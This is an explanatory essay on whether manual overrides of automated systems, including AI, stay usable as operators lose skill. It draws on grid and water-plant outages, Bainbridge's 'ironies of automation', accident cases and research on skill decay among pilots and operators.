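# Whether manual overrides stay meaningful once operators can no longer run systems unaided

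## What is a manual override, and what would make it meaningful?

A manual override is any way for a person to stop an automated system or take control of it. Overrides range from a red button on a factory robot to a crew that runs a whole plant by hand. Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, needed its crew to do this one Monday morning in July 2026, after a cyberattack shut down the computerised controls of its well and water treatment plant. The plant was running again in just under two hours, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* described workers isolating equipment and restarting machinery by hand.

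The attackers had targeted operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Operators usually reach that equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and controlling it remotely. When SCADA fails, operators can't start a pump from the control room, even if the pump itself works. Someone has to drive out to it, find the local switch and know what the water level should be before using it. Braham had people who could do this. Rules and designs for automated systems often provide for the same fallback, but it is useless unless someone present can still do the work.

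### Stopping, taking over, running unaided

People use the word "override" for three abilities that have little in common.

The easiest override is stopping the system. A mechanic can stop a lift by cutting the power to its motor. A spring-loaded brake then closes and holds the car in place while the passengers wait to be let out. A stationary lift is in a safe state, meaning a condition in which a system will do no serious harm even if nothing is controlling it. The mechanic needs to know little more than where the switch is.

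A car steering and braking itself on a motorway has no safe state so close at hand. If the automation stops working in the fast lane, cutting the engine makes matters worse. The driver has to take the wheel and keep it at least until the car is on the hard shoulder. Takeover is the moment and process of passing control from the automation to a person, and in a car it is hard because it has to happen quickly. Most drivers still know how to drive, but in the seconds they have, they may not work out what the lorry in the next lane is doing.

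Operators can easily stop a power grid by opening the right breakers, but this causes a blackout, which is the harm an override ought to prevent. The grid therefore has no useful safe state. Its operators need unaided operation, which means running the system at an acceptable level, for as long as needed, without the automation that normally runs it. An acceptable level may be well below normal. A utility can commit in advance to a minimum service level, the reduced output it will maintain when its normal controls are unavailable.

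*Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), published by the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an industry body, considers a total loss of SCADA across several regions for several days. Utilities would also lose the energy management system, the software that helps operators balance supply and demand and foresee overloads. They would have to use people, trucks and telephones instead. NATF expected this to be less efficient and less reliable, and to use up the same staff who would be trying to repair the failed systems. It concluded that this way of working "cannot be maintained indefinitely".

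A study in the same year by staff of the US energy regulator and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation was more encouraging. FERC (2017) examined eight organisations that would have to rebuild the grid after a blackout. It found that all eight could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS by sending field operators to monitor and switch equipment on site, although the work would take longer. This finding calls for some caution because the eight were volunteers, and the study team had sought organisations with a reputation for competence and experience of hurricanes or earlier blackouts. The team relied on documents, discussions and site visits. Restarting a dead grid once is also a shorter job than keeping a live one running for a week. The two findings are compatible because skilled people can do without the software for a while, at a lower standard and with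 much more labour. Running a large grid permanently without it still looks out of reach, whether or not the control room has a stop button.

### What a usable override requires

Whether the job is a ten-second takeover or a week on the valves, an override that works on the day depends on six conditions.

- A control path that still functions. Some route must lead from the person to the machine, and it must survive whatever disabled the automation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that malfunctions.
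- Information that the person can trust. Taking over calls for situation awareness: knowing what state the system is in, what that means and what it will do next. The displays may have failed along with the controls, or may show stale values. Grid operators who lose their EMS also lose the tools that estimate the present state of the network and work out what would happen if another line failed.
- Skill. Somebody present must be able to do the work, under pressure and without the usual help. A person can lose an ability through lack of use, which is skill fade. A whole workforce can lose it too, through skill fade or because newcomers never acquired the skill in the first place. That wider decline is deskilling.
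- Enough time. Sterz and colleagues point out that a warning a few seconds ahead may leave no chance to understand the problem, and that an option open for a split second may be no option at all. People who were monitoring rather than controlling also respond more slowly and less well when they must take over. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued as early as 1983 that automation itself weakens the people it relies on as a backup.
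- Enough people. One of the capabilities that NATF lists for running a grid without its software is the "Human Remote Terminal Unit", in effect a person at a substation doing the job of the device that normally reports from it. A large network needs many of them, in shifts.
- Authority to act, at a cost the person can bear. An operator may have the button and the knowledge and still leave the button alone, because pressing it halts a production line and she will have to explain why. Sterz and colleagues suspect that overseers who must file a report after each override will sometimes let a doubtful output stand.

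All six conditions have to hold at once, because none of them can make up for a missing one. An expert who cannot see the tank level may overfill the tank, and a full crew with perfect information cannot turn a valve that has no handwheel. As an illustration, if each condition held 90% of the time and failed independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53% of the time (0.9^6). Real failures tend to cluster, since one attack can both blank the screens and cut the remote controls. Clustering makes it somewhat more likely that all six hold together, but never more likely than that the weakest condition holds on its own.

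A surplus in one condition can partly make up for a shortfall in another. An operator who is out of practice can look up the procedure if there is an hour to spare. Field crews with radios can replace a failed remote link, as the eight organisations in the FERC study planned. How much skill or time is enough therefore depends on what else is available, and no single set of thresholds fits every system. But no surplus can make up for a condition that is entirely missing. A nominal override is one that exists in hardware or on paper but that the people present could not use successfully in time.

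### What the research on AI oversight includes, and what it omits

Engineers have worried about operators for decades. More recently, people have tried to state exact conditions for a human check on AI, partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

Sterz and colleagues gave the most exact statement of what makes human oversight effective. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective in it if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation and the available remedies. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the open courses of action and follow through, and fitting intentions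 mean that the person wants to do the job properly. On their account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Much of this matches the six conditions. Causal power covers the control path, and epistemic access covers information. The six conditions assume that the operator is willing, whereas fitting intentions make this an explicit requirement. An override fails if the operator is bored or hostile, just as it fails if a control cable is cut.

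Sterz and colleagues, however, deliberately leave skill out as a separate condition. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence is already bound up with the four conditions they list. They grant that someone without it is unlikely to be effective. Their position is philosophically defensible, and skill can even be read into their definition of self-control, since an operator who does not know how to restart a pump cannot follow through on the decision to restart it. But their examples of lost self-control are sleep deprivation, intoxication, seizures and work so dull that the mind wanders. An auditor who used the four conditions as a checklist could easily pass a plant where every operator is alert, informed and well-meaning but none has ever worked the valves. Skill should be listed separately because its loss is hard to see. An operator can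 test a stop button by pressing it without revealing a lost skill, which becomes apparent only when somebody tries to use it.

Sterz and colleagues also distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. This distinction is right but incomplete. An operator who has good reason to halt the line, but expects to lose her job if she is wrong, has an option she will probably not take.

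*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, looks at what oversight is like for the person doing it. In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI model had graded, a little under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. The paper concludes that interfaces must sustain motivation as well as supply information, and the workshops show how a shortage of time can reduce that motivation. However, the participants were experts who could grade the answers themselves, and nobody had to carry on with the AI switched off. The study therefore has little bearing on staffing, meaning whether enough people would be on hand to do all the work the machine had been doing.

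The account closest to the six conditions is *Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant signals are available, whether overseers can detect them, and whether they interpret them correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the person has the authority, skills, willingness, situation awareness and coordination with others needed to act. They also ask whether the action is feasible, given the effort, time, economic cost and harm to reputation involved. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise that oversight needs, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

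They set conditions for whether someone can intervene, but none for how long staff could keep things going afterwards. The gap shows in how they rank three aims of oversight, from easiest to hardest: handover, where a person takes over from a failing system; error detection; and synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. That order is plausible for a tool that reads brain scans, because a radiologist who takes over simply reads the scan. It does not apply to a grid that has lost its control software for days, because the hard part begins with the handover.

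### Meaningful human control

A separate body of work uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that a person who just presses a button whenever a light comes on is not meaningfully in control, but they had not agreed on what more was needed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered an account of this by adapting philosophical theories of free will and responsibility.

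They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. A weapon that classifies every rocket of a certain make as friendly fails this test, because it would let an enemy rocket of that make through. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects.

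Neither condition requires anyone who can run the system by hand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that control need not be direct or close in space and time. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* makes the same point about cars, arguing that this kind of control depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons, and less on a causal link between controller and machine. A driverless shuttle on a fenced track, built by engineers who understand it and accept responsibility for it, could therefore be under meaningful human control without a steering wheel.

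The theory gives operators some attention. For assisted cruise control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for research into when drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part, and for training and licensing to fill the gaps. They also discuss a pilot who can override an automatic collision-avoidance system and has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later finds himself locked in, the responsibility traces back to him. If he checked properly but a designer or mechanic had failed in their duty, it may trace back to them. In both cases the theory can identify who should answer for the collision, but this does not ensure that anyone on board can prevent it.

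## Why does automation weaken the people it relies on as a backup?

Automation itself weakens two of the six conditions for a usable override, skill and situation awareness. Bainbridge (1983) explained how in *Ironies of Automation*, using "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. She studied operators in the process industries, where people control continuous flows of heat, liquids and chemicals. Her paper dealt with the usual arrangement, in which a computer runs the plant and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

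### What the designer leaves behind

She wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator from the system. Human error remains, because designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. The operator remains too, because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought for how a person is to do it. Those remaining tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

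When automation fails, operators have to steady the process by hand, which requires a fine sense of how large a correction to make and when. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target. People lose this fine control when they stop practising, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner.

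Operators who have lost their feel for a process can make an error worse by trying to correct it. Suppose a vessel is 10 degrees too hot and needs a correction of 10 degrees. An operator who corrects by 2.2 times the error leaves it 12 degrees too cold, then 14.4 degrees too hot, and the error keeps growing. Bad timing also does damage, even if every correction is the right size. If each correction takes effect only after the operator has made the next one, the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and keeps swinging indefinitely. An expert avoids this by acting on what she knows the process will do. An operator without that knowledge must wait for each result, and if the result looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his last correction was wrong.

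Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes an accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit to silence them, which made the ship's turns worse. They then left the second mate in charge of the bridge. He saw the turns growing, switched the system off and steered by hand, but his corrections enlarged the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch, a former US accident investigator who had worked on the case, thought it followed Bainbridge's prediction almost exactly. But his account doesn't show that the mate had once steered better. The mate was more clearly handicapped by not knowing how his seniors had set the system.

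Bainbridge treated the lack of a current picture of the process as a separate handicap from lost skill. A person controlling a process builds up this picture over time from predictions, recent decisions and planned next steps. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation at once has had no such chance, and can act quickly only on minimal information. Practice doesn't solve this problem, because even a highly skilled operator who trained recently doesn't have a current picture of the process when they take over.

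Finding the fault also takes long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and never thought about since. She added that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Trainees who hear the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so operators have to fill the gaps with knowledge they no longer use in their job.

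Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may also be out of practice. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and for more than 17 hours controllers in Edmonton attributed the alarms to a harmless gap in the flow. Strauch recounts that they called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. The controllers ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break. Over 800,000 gallons escaped. Investigators found that the controllers' simulator training had become routine and had not prepared them for this fault.

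People usually take over because something is already wrong, and the usual actions may not be enough, so all of this matters more than it would during ordinary manual work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that moment needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation tends to leave the operator less skilled, with the extra work of correcting their own mistakes.

### Watching for a fault that almost never comes

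Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for an operator to do a job that consists only of watching and calling for help if necessary. Psychologists had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators log the readings is a weak safeguard, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

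Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting the drift until it no longer can. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs and disengaged only when it reached its limit, leaving the pilots to take over when it could no longer correct the problem. The aircraft fell into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

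Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. A computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. At best, she can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what she should base her assessment on.

Bainbridge also worried about what such work does to people. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. A monitoring job is boring yet carries great responsibility, and it gives the worker no chance to acquire or keep the abilities this responsibility requires.

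### Living off the last manual operators

For overrides, the most important sentence in Bainbridge's paper may be the only one about people who never had the skill, rather than those who once had it. She wrote that there was "some concern" that the automated systems of her day depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She offered no data and did not develop the point.

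Operators who are out of practice can refresh their skills, but recruits who arrive after the automation have none to refresh, because it has removed the daily work through which recruits used to learn. The plant therefore gradually loses skills that it no longer replaces, and for a long time the loss has no visible effect.

Suppose a plant automates when all its operators have run it by hand. Each year 5% of the remaining original operators leave, and their replacements have only worked in the automated plant. After ten years, a randomly picked shift of four still has a 97% chance of including someone who has run the plant by hand. That chance drops to 83% after 20 years and 62% after 30. The fall could be more sudden, because people who joined together tend to retire together. These figures also overstate how well a shift could take over, since one veteran may not be enough and may be badly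 out of practice.

Annual tests of the override would almost always succeed in the first decade, because someone on shift would know what to do. Managers could reasonably take those results as proof that the fallback works, and might even cut manual training because of them. The same test could then fail some years later, even though the equipment and written procedure hadn't changed. Testing only the switch would never reveal that operators had lost the skill.

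Surgeons have met a similar problem without automation. Most gallbladder removals are now keyhole operations, so trainees get much less practice at open surgery, which surgeons still switch to in difficult cases. Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger (2016), in *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?*, counted the open operations that graduating trainees had performed in three periods between 1981 and 2013. HospiMedica's *Shift to Minimally Invasive Techniques Impairs Surgeon’s Skills* quoted researchers who feared that surgeons converting in mid-operation would not know how to handle a very complicated patient with severe inflammation. *Failing to prepare* (2025), a national review of surgical training, reported that trainees were performing fewer bile-duct X-rays during surgery and warned of a future workforce without enough experience of them.

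The parallel is imperfect because a keyhole surgeon is still operating. Counts of operations also measure practice rather than how well surgeons cope when a case goes wrong. But they support a claim Bainbridge made without data, that a better method can deprive newcomers of experience in the method they must fall back on. One remedy HospiMedica reported was a fellowship under senior surgeons, which works only if it starts before those who learned the old method retire.

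How far the generational argument applies depends on how people enter the job. Commercial pilots usually begin on simple aircraft without automation, as Strauch notes, so even new airline pilots have flown by hand. A recruit to an automated water plant may have had no similar training on manual systems.

Automation can also hide the fact that someone never learned the job properly. Strauch gives the example of a captain whose turboprop crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed two flight examinations on his first attempt, and had trouble with instrument approaches both times. In the turboprop he typically let the autopilot fly these approaches, and for at least 90 days he flew in good visibility. Then he had to make an instrument approach in cloud and light snow. The autopilot held the flight path accurately, but he had to control the airspeed himself, and he let it fall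 until the aircraft stalled.

### How the argument has fared

Strauch counted some 1,800 citations of Bainbridge's paper by late 2016, but found the problems it described unresolved and, if anything, more widespread. Designers had kept adding functions that operators had no time to master in training. The US aviation regulator reported in 2013 that pilots in many cases taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Publicity about past accidents had not stopped the errors either. Over about 30 years, three airline crews each failed to monitor an airspeed that they had left to the automation. One crew's airline had discouraged even occasional manual flying, although Bainbridge had recommended regular hands-on practice decades earlier.

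Strauch doubted that anyone could fully resolve the ironies. Developers cannot promise a fault-free system, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human backup, which the automation will keep weakening.

The accidents he describes show that Bainbridge's mechanisms are plausible, but not how often takeovers fail. He chose cases that fitted her account, and smooth takeovers do not produce accident reports. Several of the cases also involved bad settings, confusing displays or poor training, any of which could have caused even an operator with intact manual skills to fail.

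### When the automation learns

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argued that all the problems Bainbridge identified also apply to AI, and that machine learning adds some more. She had earlier described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed.

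People predict what a machine will do using a mental model, their own idea of how it works. Conventional automation follows rules that people wrote, so an operator can in principle learn them, although this is hard for complex systems. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data and has no distinct rules to read, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it is using. Users have to guess from experience how it works, and they often guess wrong.

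A learning system can also change after people have got used to it. In Bainbridge's plant, the operator lost skill while the machine stayed the same. With AI, an operator could keep every skill and still misjudge the system because it no longer behaves as it did last year. Endsley therefore wanted refresher training to cover changes in the AI as well as forgotten skills. This is easier to arrange when developers change the system only at set releases than when it keeps learning in use, because operators know to retrain at each release.

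People are also poor judges of how much they are missing. Endsley cites her own analysis of 37 studies, which found very little correlation between people's actual situation awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Someone who doesn't know they have lost track of the situation has no reason to look harder or take over early.

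When AI gives advice, the person checking it may not be judging independently. People tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for evidence around it, so they can carry its errors into their review. Fluent language makes this worse by removing cues that would normally make a reader cautious, such as conflicting data or a doubtful source.

Part of Endsley's article is out of date. One of the ironies she listed was that AI was "still not that intelligent", and her evidence was the chatbots and vision systems of 2023. Her argument about people taking over from automation doesn't depend on that claim. If the automation conundrum is right, more capable AI will leave people less able to step in.

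### What would refute the argument

Some steps in Bainbridge's argument are true almost by definition. If designers automate part of a job, someone must do the rest, and if people step in only when the automation fails, they step in when something is wrong. Her other steps are claims about people that evidence could refute. She would be wrong about hand control if operators who had only monitored a plant for years could steady it as smoothly as those who had never stopped controlling it. Her claim about later generations would be wrong if recruits who joined after automation could, without extra training, run the plant by hand as well as the veterans.

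One experiment with professionals went against the general prediction. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the "lumberjack" model, under which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, as a taller tree falls harder. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with varying degrees of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

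The model's proponents, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the failure in the simulator was a valve that would not close. The software guiding the crews through the procedure never failed, so nobody had to manage without it. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews, and that awareness was measured by asking crews which readings were important rather than what the readings currently were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

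The objection about the software is persuasive. An aid that survives a fault may well help people deal with it, but an override matters most when the aid itself has stopped working. Wickens and colleagues had less positive evidence. Their review of 18 studies supported the model, but they conceded that it lacked real operators in complex workplaces, and they called the question open for such settings. A simulator session also cannot test the loss of skill over years or changes in staff over decades. Testing these would require comparing people hired before and after automation, on the same plant, with the automation off.

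### Worse backups and fewer accidents

Even if Bainbridge was right at every step, automation could still do more good than harm. Strauch himself reports that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power have become less frequent. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States; when he wrote in 2017, the country's most recent fatal airliner crash had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training together, so automation accounts for only part of the improvement. In mining, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, report that driverless trucks have demonstrably reduced collision risk over more than ten years of use.

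Automation can make people much worse at taking over and still save lives, because they rarely have to do it. Suppose that operators running a plant by hand face 100 dangerous situations a year and mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident a year. Automation then handles 98 of them safely. The operators, now out of practice, mishandle 20% of the remaining two, so accidents fall to 0.4 a year. The plant is safer, provided the remaining accidents are no more severe than the old ones.

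But anyone who counted the automation's full benefits and still assumed those operators had their old 99% success rate would expect only 0.02 accidents a year, a twentieth of the true figure. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, where people seldom need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Strauch explains that companies seldom make that investment because training costs money and earns none, so they have little financial reason to do more than the regulator requires.

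## How fast do unused skills fade, and which go first?

How much practice operators need depends on how quickly they lose their skills without it. Psychologists have measured this since the early 1900s, usually by teaching people a task, testing them, and testing them again after a break. They know a fair amount about the first few months without practice, but much less about the years or decades that an operator may spend watching a reliable machine.

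### How much people lose

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies of skill loss, covering 8,719 people, in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores differ, to put typing speeds and flying errors on one scale. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people tested within a day had lost nothing, while those who had gone more than a year without practice had lost 1.27 standard deviations.

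A loss of that size means that the average person now does worse than about 90% of the group did straight after training, not that they have lost 90% of the skill or any other particular share of it. Arthur and colleagues seem to confuse the two in their discussion, where they put the loss after a year at 1.4 and wrote that the average participant was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level. But 92% is roughly the share of the freshly trained group that would have beaten that participant.

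Whether such a loss matters depends on the job. Suppose trained operators take 10 minutes on average to restart a pump by hand, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and a tank overflows after 12 minutes. About 84% of them finish in time. After a loss of 1.27 standard deviations, the average rises to about 12.5 minutes and only about 39% finish in time. If the tank took an hour to overflow, the same loss would be harmless.

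The 1998 figures show a larger loss in the second week (1.52 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65). People probably didn't regain skill without practice; the studies at each interval tested different people on different tasks. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, and the figure for more than a year is based on only three results.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) drew on 457 sources and kept only tasks in which people had to move or handle something, so reciting a procedure didn't count. Tatel fitted a straight line to the losses, which gives the following estimates in standard deviations.

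| Time without regular use | Tasks scored on speed | Tasks scored on accuracy | Tasks scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 12 months | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 24 months | 1.66 | 2.12 | 2.07 |

A loss of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the freshly trained group to about the 16th percentile. Someone who started at the 90th percentile drops to about the 61st, so the best operators can lose that much and still be above the middle of the group. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this analysis, reports that people had lost half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for tasks scored on both.

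A plant manager still can't use these numbers to set a retraining date. Time without practice accounted for only about 14% of the variation between the accuracy results, so most of the difference between tasks had some other cause. Only 14 of the 493 gaps that Tatel examined were longer than a year, and Tatel excluded two of those, of five and ten years, because they would have distorted the fitted line. The estimates therefore end at two years, and operators of a reliable plant may go much longer than that without using the manual controls.

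Some of the lost skill comes back quickly. Tatel describes early experiments in which psychologists used themselves as subjects, including one who learned to type and tested himself again 25 and 50 years later, when he was over 80. The subjects usually did worse at first than when they had stopped practising, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. A crew that has to run a plant by hand for a week may therefore improve as the week goes on, but a driver who has ten seconds to take the wheel has no time to relearn.

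Most of the evidence on skill loss in dangerous work comes from medicine. In *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020), Vlasblom and colleagues reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, 39 on medicine and one on aviation. Most showed that competence declines over time. Novices who did not practise after their first training lost the skill faster than both novices who did and groups with some experience. The reviewers could not say how often people need refresher training, and called for more research outside medicine. The decline can be severe. Tatel cites a result in which only 5% of medical students could pass the test two years after qualifying in first aid and basic life support.

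### Why thinking skills usually go first

Operators who take over a plant have to decide what to do as well as handle the equipment. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which require strength or coordination, and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which require interpreting information, solving problems and making decisions.

Tatel's work also suggests that physical skills fade less over short gaps. When Tatel applied the 1998 method to the older studies of physical skills alone, people had lost only 0.13 standard deviations of accuracy within a week, compared with 1.01 in the wider mix of tasks that Arthur and colleagues had used. This advantage may not last, because the loss on physical skills was 2.51 standard deviations after more than a year, although that figure is based on only seven results.

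Some earlier researchers had expected cognitive skills to last longer than physical ones, because people can rehearse them in their heads without the equipment. Arthur and colleagues accepted this reasoning but left out every study in which people had rehearsed during the gap, since they counted rehearsal as practice. Their result therefore applies to people who had stopped thinking about the task. An operator who keeps predicting what the automation will do next is rehearsing, and may keep the skill for longer than one who waits for an alarm.

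Researchers disagree about whether fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight, fade faster than continuous tasks, such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found less loss on fixed sequences (0.71 against 1.04), which surprised them because most earlier reviewers had found more. They suspected their sample was the reason, since 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks also involved cognitive work. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, Wang later found greater loss on fixed sequences and on mentally demanding tasks. The older view looks more likely to be right, given that Arthur and colleagues doubted their own result. If it is, manual restarts are especially vulnerable to skill loss, because operators have to do many steps in the correct order.

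Tests that measure only accuracy or only speed can also miss skill fade. In the 1998 analysis, accuracy fell about three times as much as speed. In Tatel's larger set they fell at similar rates, and Tatel warned that the two are hard to separate, because people can make fewer mistakes by slowing down or save time by being careless. An out-of-practice operator may get every step right in a drill only by taking twice as long. A useful test has to record both errors and time, and compare the time taken with the time a real failure would allow.

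Arthur and colleagues also found a loss of 0.94 standard deviations when people took the second test in the same place and in the same way as the first, and 2.07 when either had changed. Only four results came from changed settings, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, a drill in the usual room with the usual script probably overstates how well the same people would cope in a real emergency.

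### What airline pilots could still do

Airline pilots are especially informative because they once learned to do by hand much of what their automation now does. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. All reported considerable early training in flying on basic instruments alone, without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to practise, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well.

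The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. On the approach to the runway, they missed 3 of 96 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and never strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. They had more trouble in the rush after an abandoned landing, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which holds the planned route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned in the beacon. After that, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise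 without such an error. The pilots could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns crews of instrument failures and fed the pilots false readings. Almost all of them noticed that something was wrong, but many then failed to act on it. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although the cockpit also had a working one. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 set off the stall warning. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning four times or more. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

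About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and about 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and, when the airspeed readings failed, set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues concluded that whether pilots keep their thinking skills may depend on whether they actively follow what the automation is doing.

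That explanation fits the point about mental rehearsal, but a single test of 16 pilots cannot establish it. Casner and colleagues had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots whose minds wander may also be less careful navigators, however much they practise.

Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that partly makes up for this weakness. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations. The rules for pilots still reflect this difference. A pilot may fly alone in good visibility after almost two years off, but may fly on instruments after no more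 than six months off.

### Is hand control safe, then?

For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments and measured how far they drifted from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Long-haul crews, who make fewer landings and so get less practice, drifted further than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had found a similar link with recent practice in 2010, so long experience seems to protect hand-flying skill less than pilots might hope.

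This result and Casner and colleagues' finding that hand control was largely intact can both be true, because the two teams measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so a pilot could wobble much more than he used to and still stay within 10 knots and 300 feet. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the size of the wobble. Casner and colleagues also described their pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty and recommended more practice.

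Haslbeck and Hoermann also did not compare hand control with navigation or fault-finding, so their result cannot show that hand control fades faster. The two studies are compatible if pilots without recent practice fly less precisely but usually well enough, while some of their thinking skills fail outright. The lost precision matters little in calm weather with everything else working. It could cause an accident in a gusty crosswind, or in a chemical plant already close to its temperature limit, where an operator has no margin for imprecise corrections.

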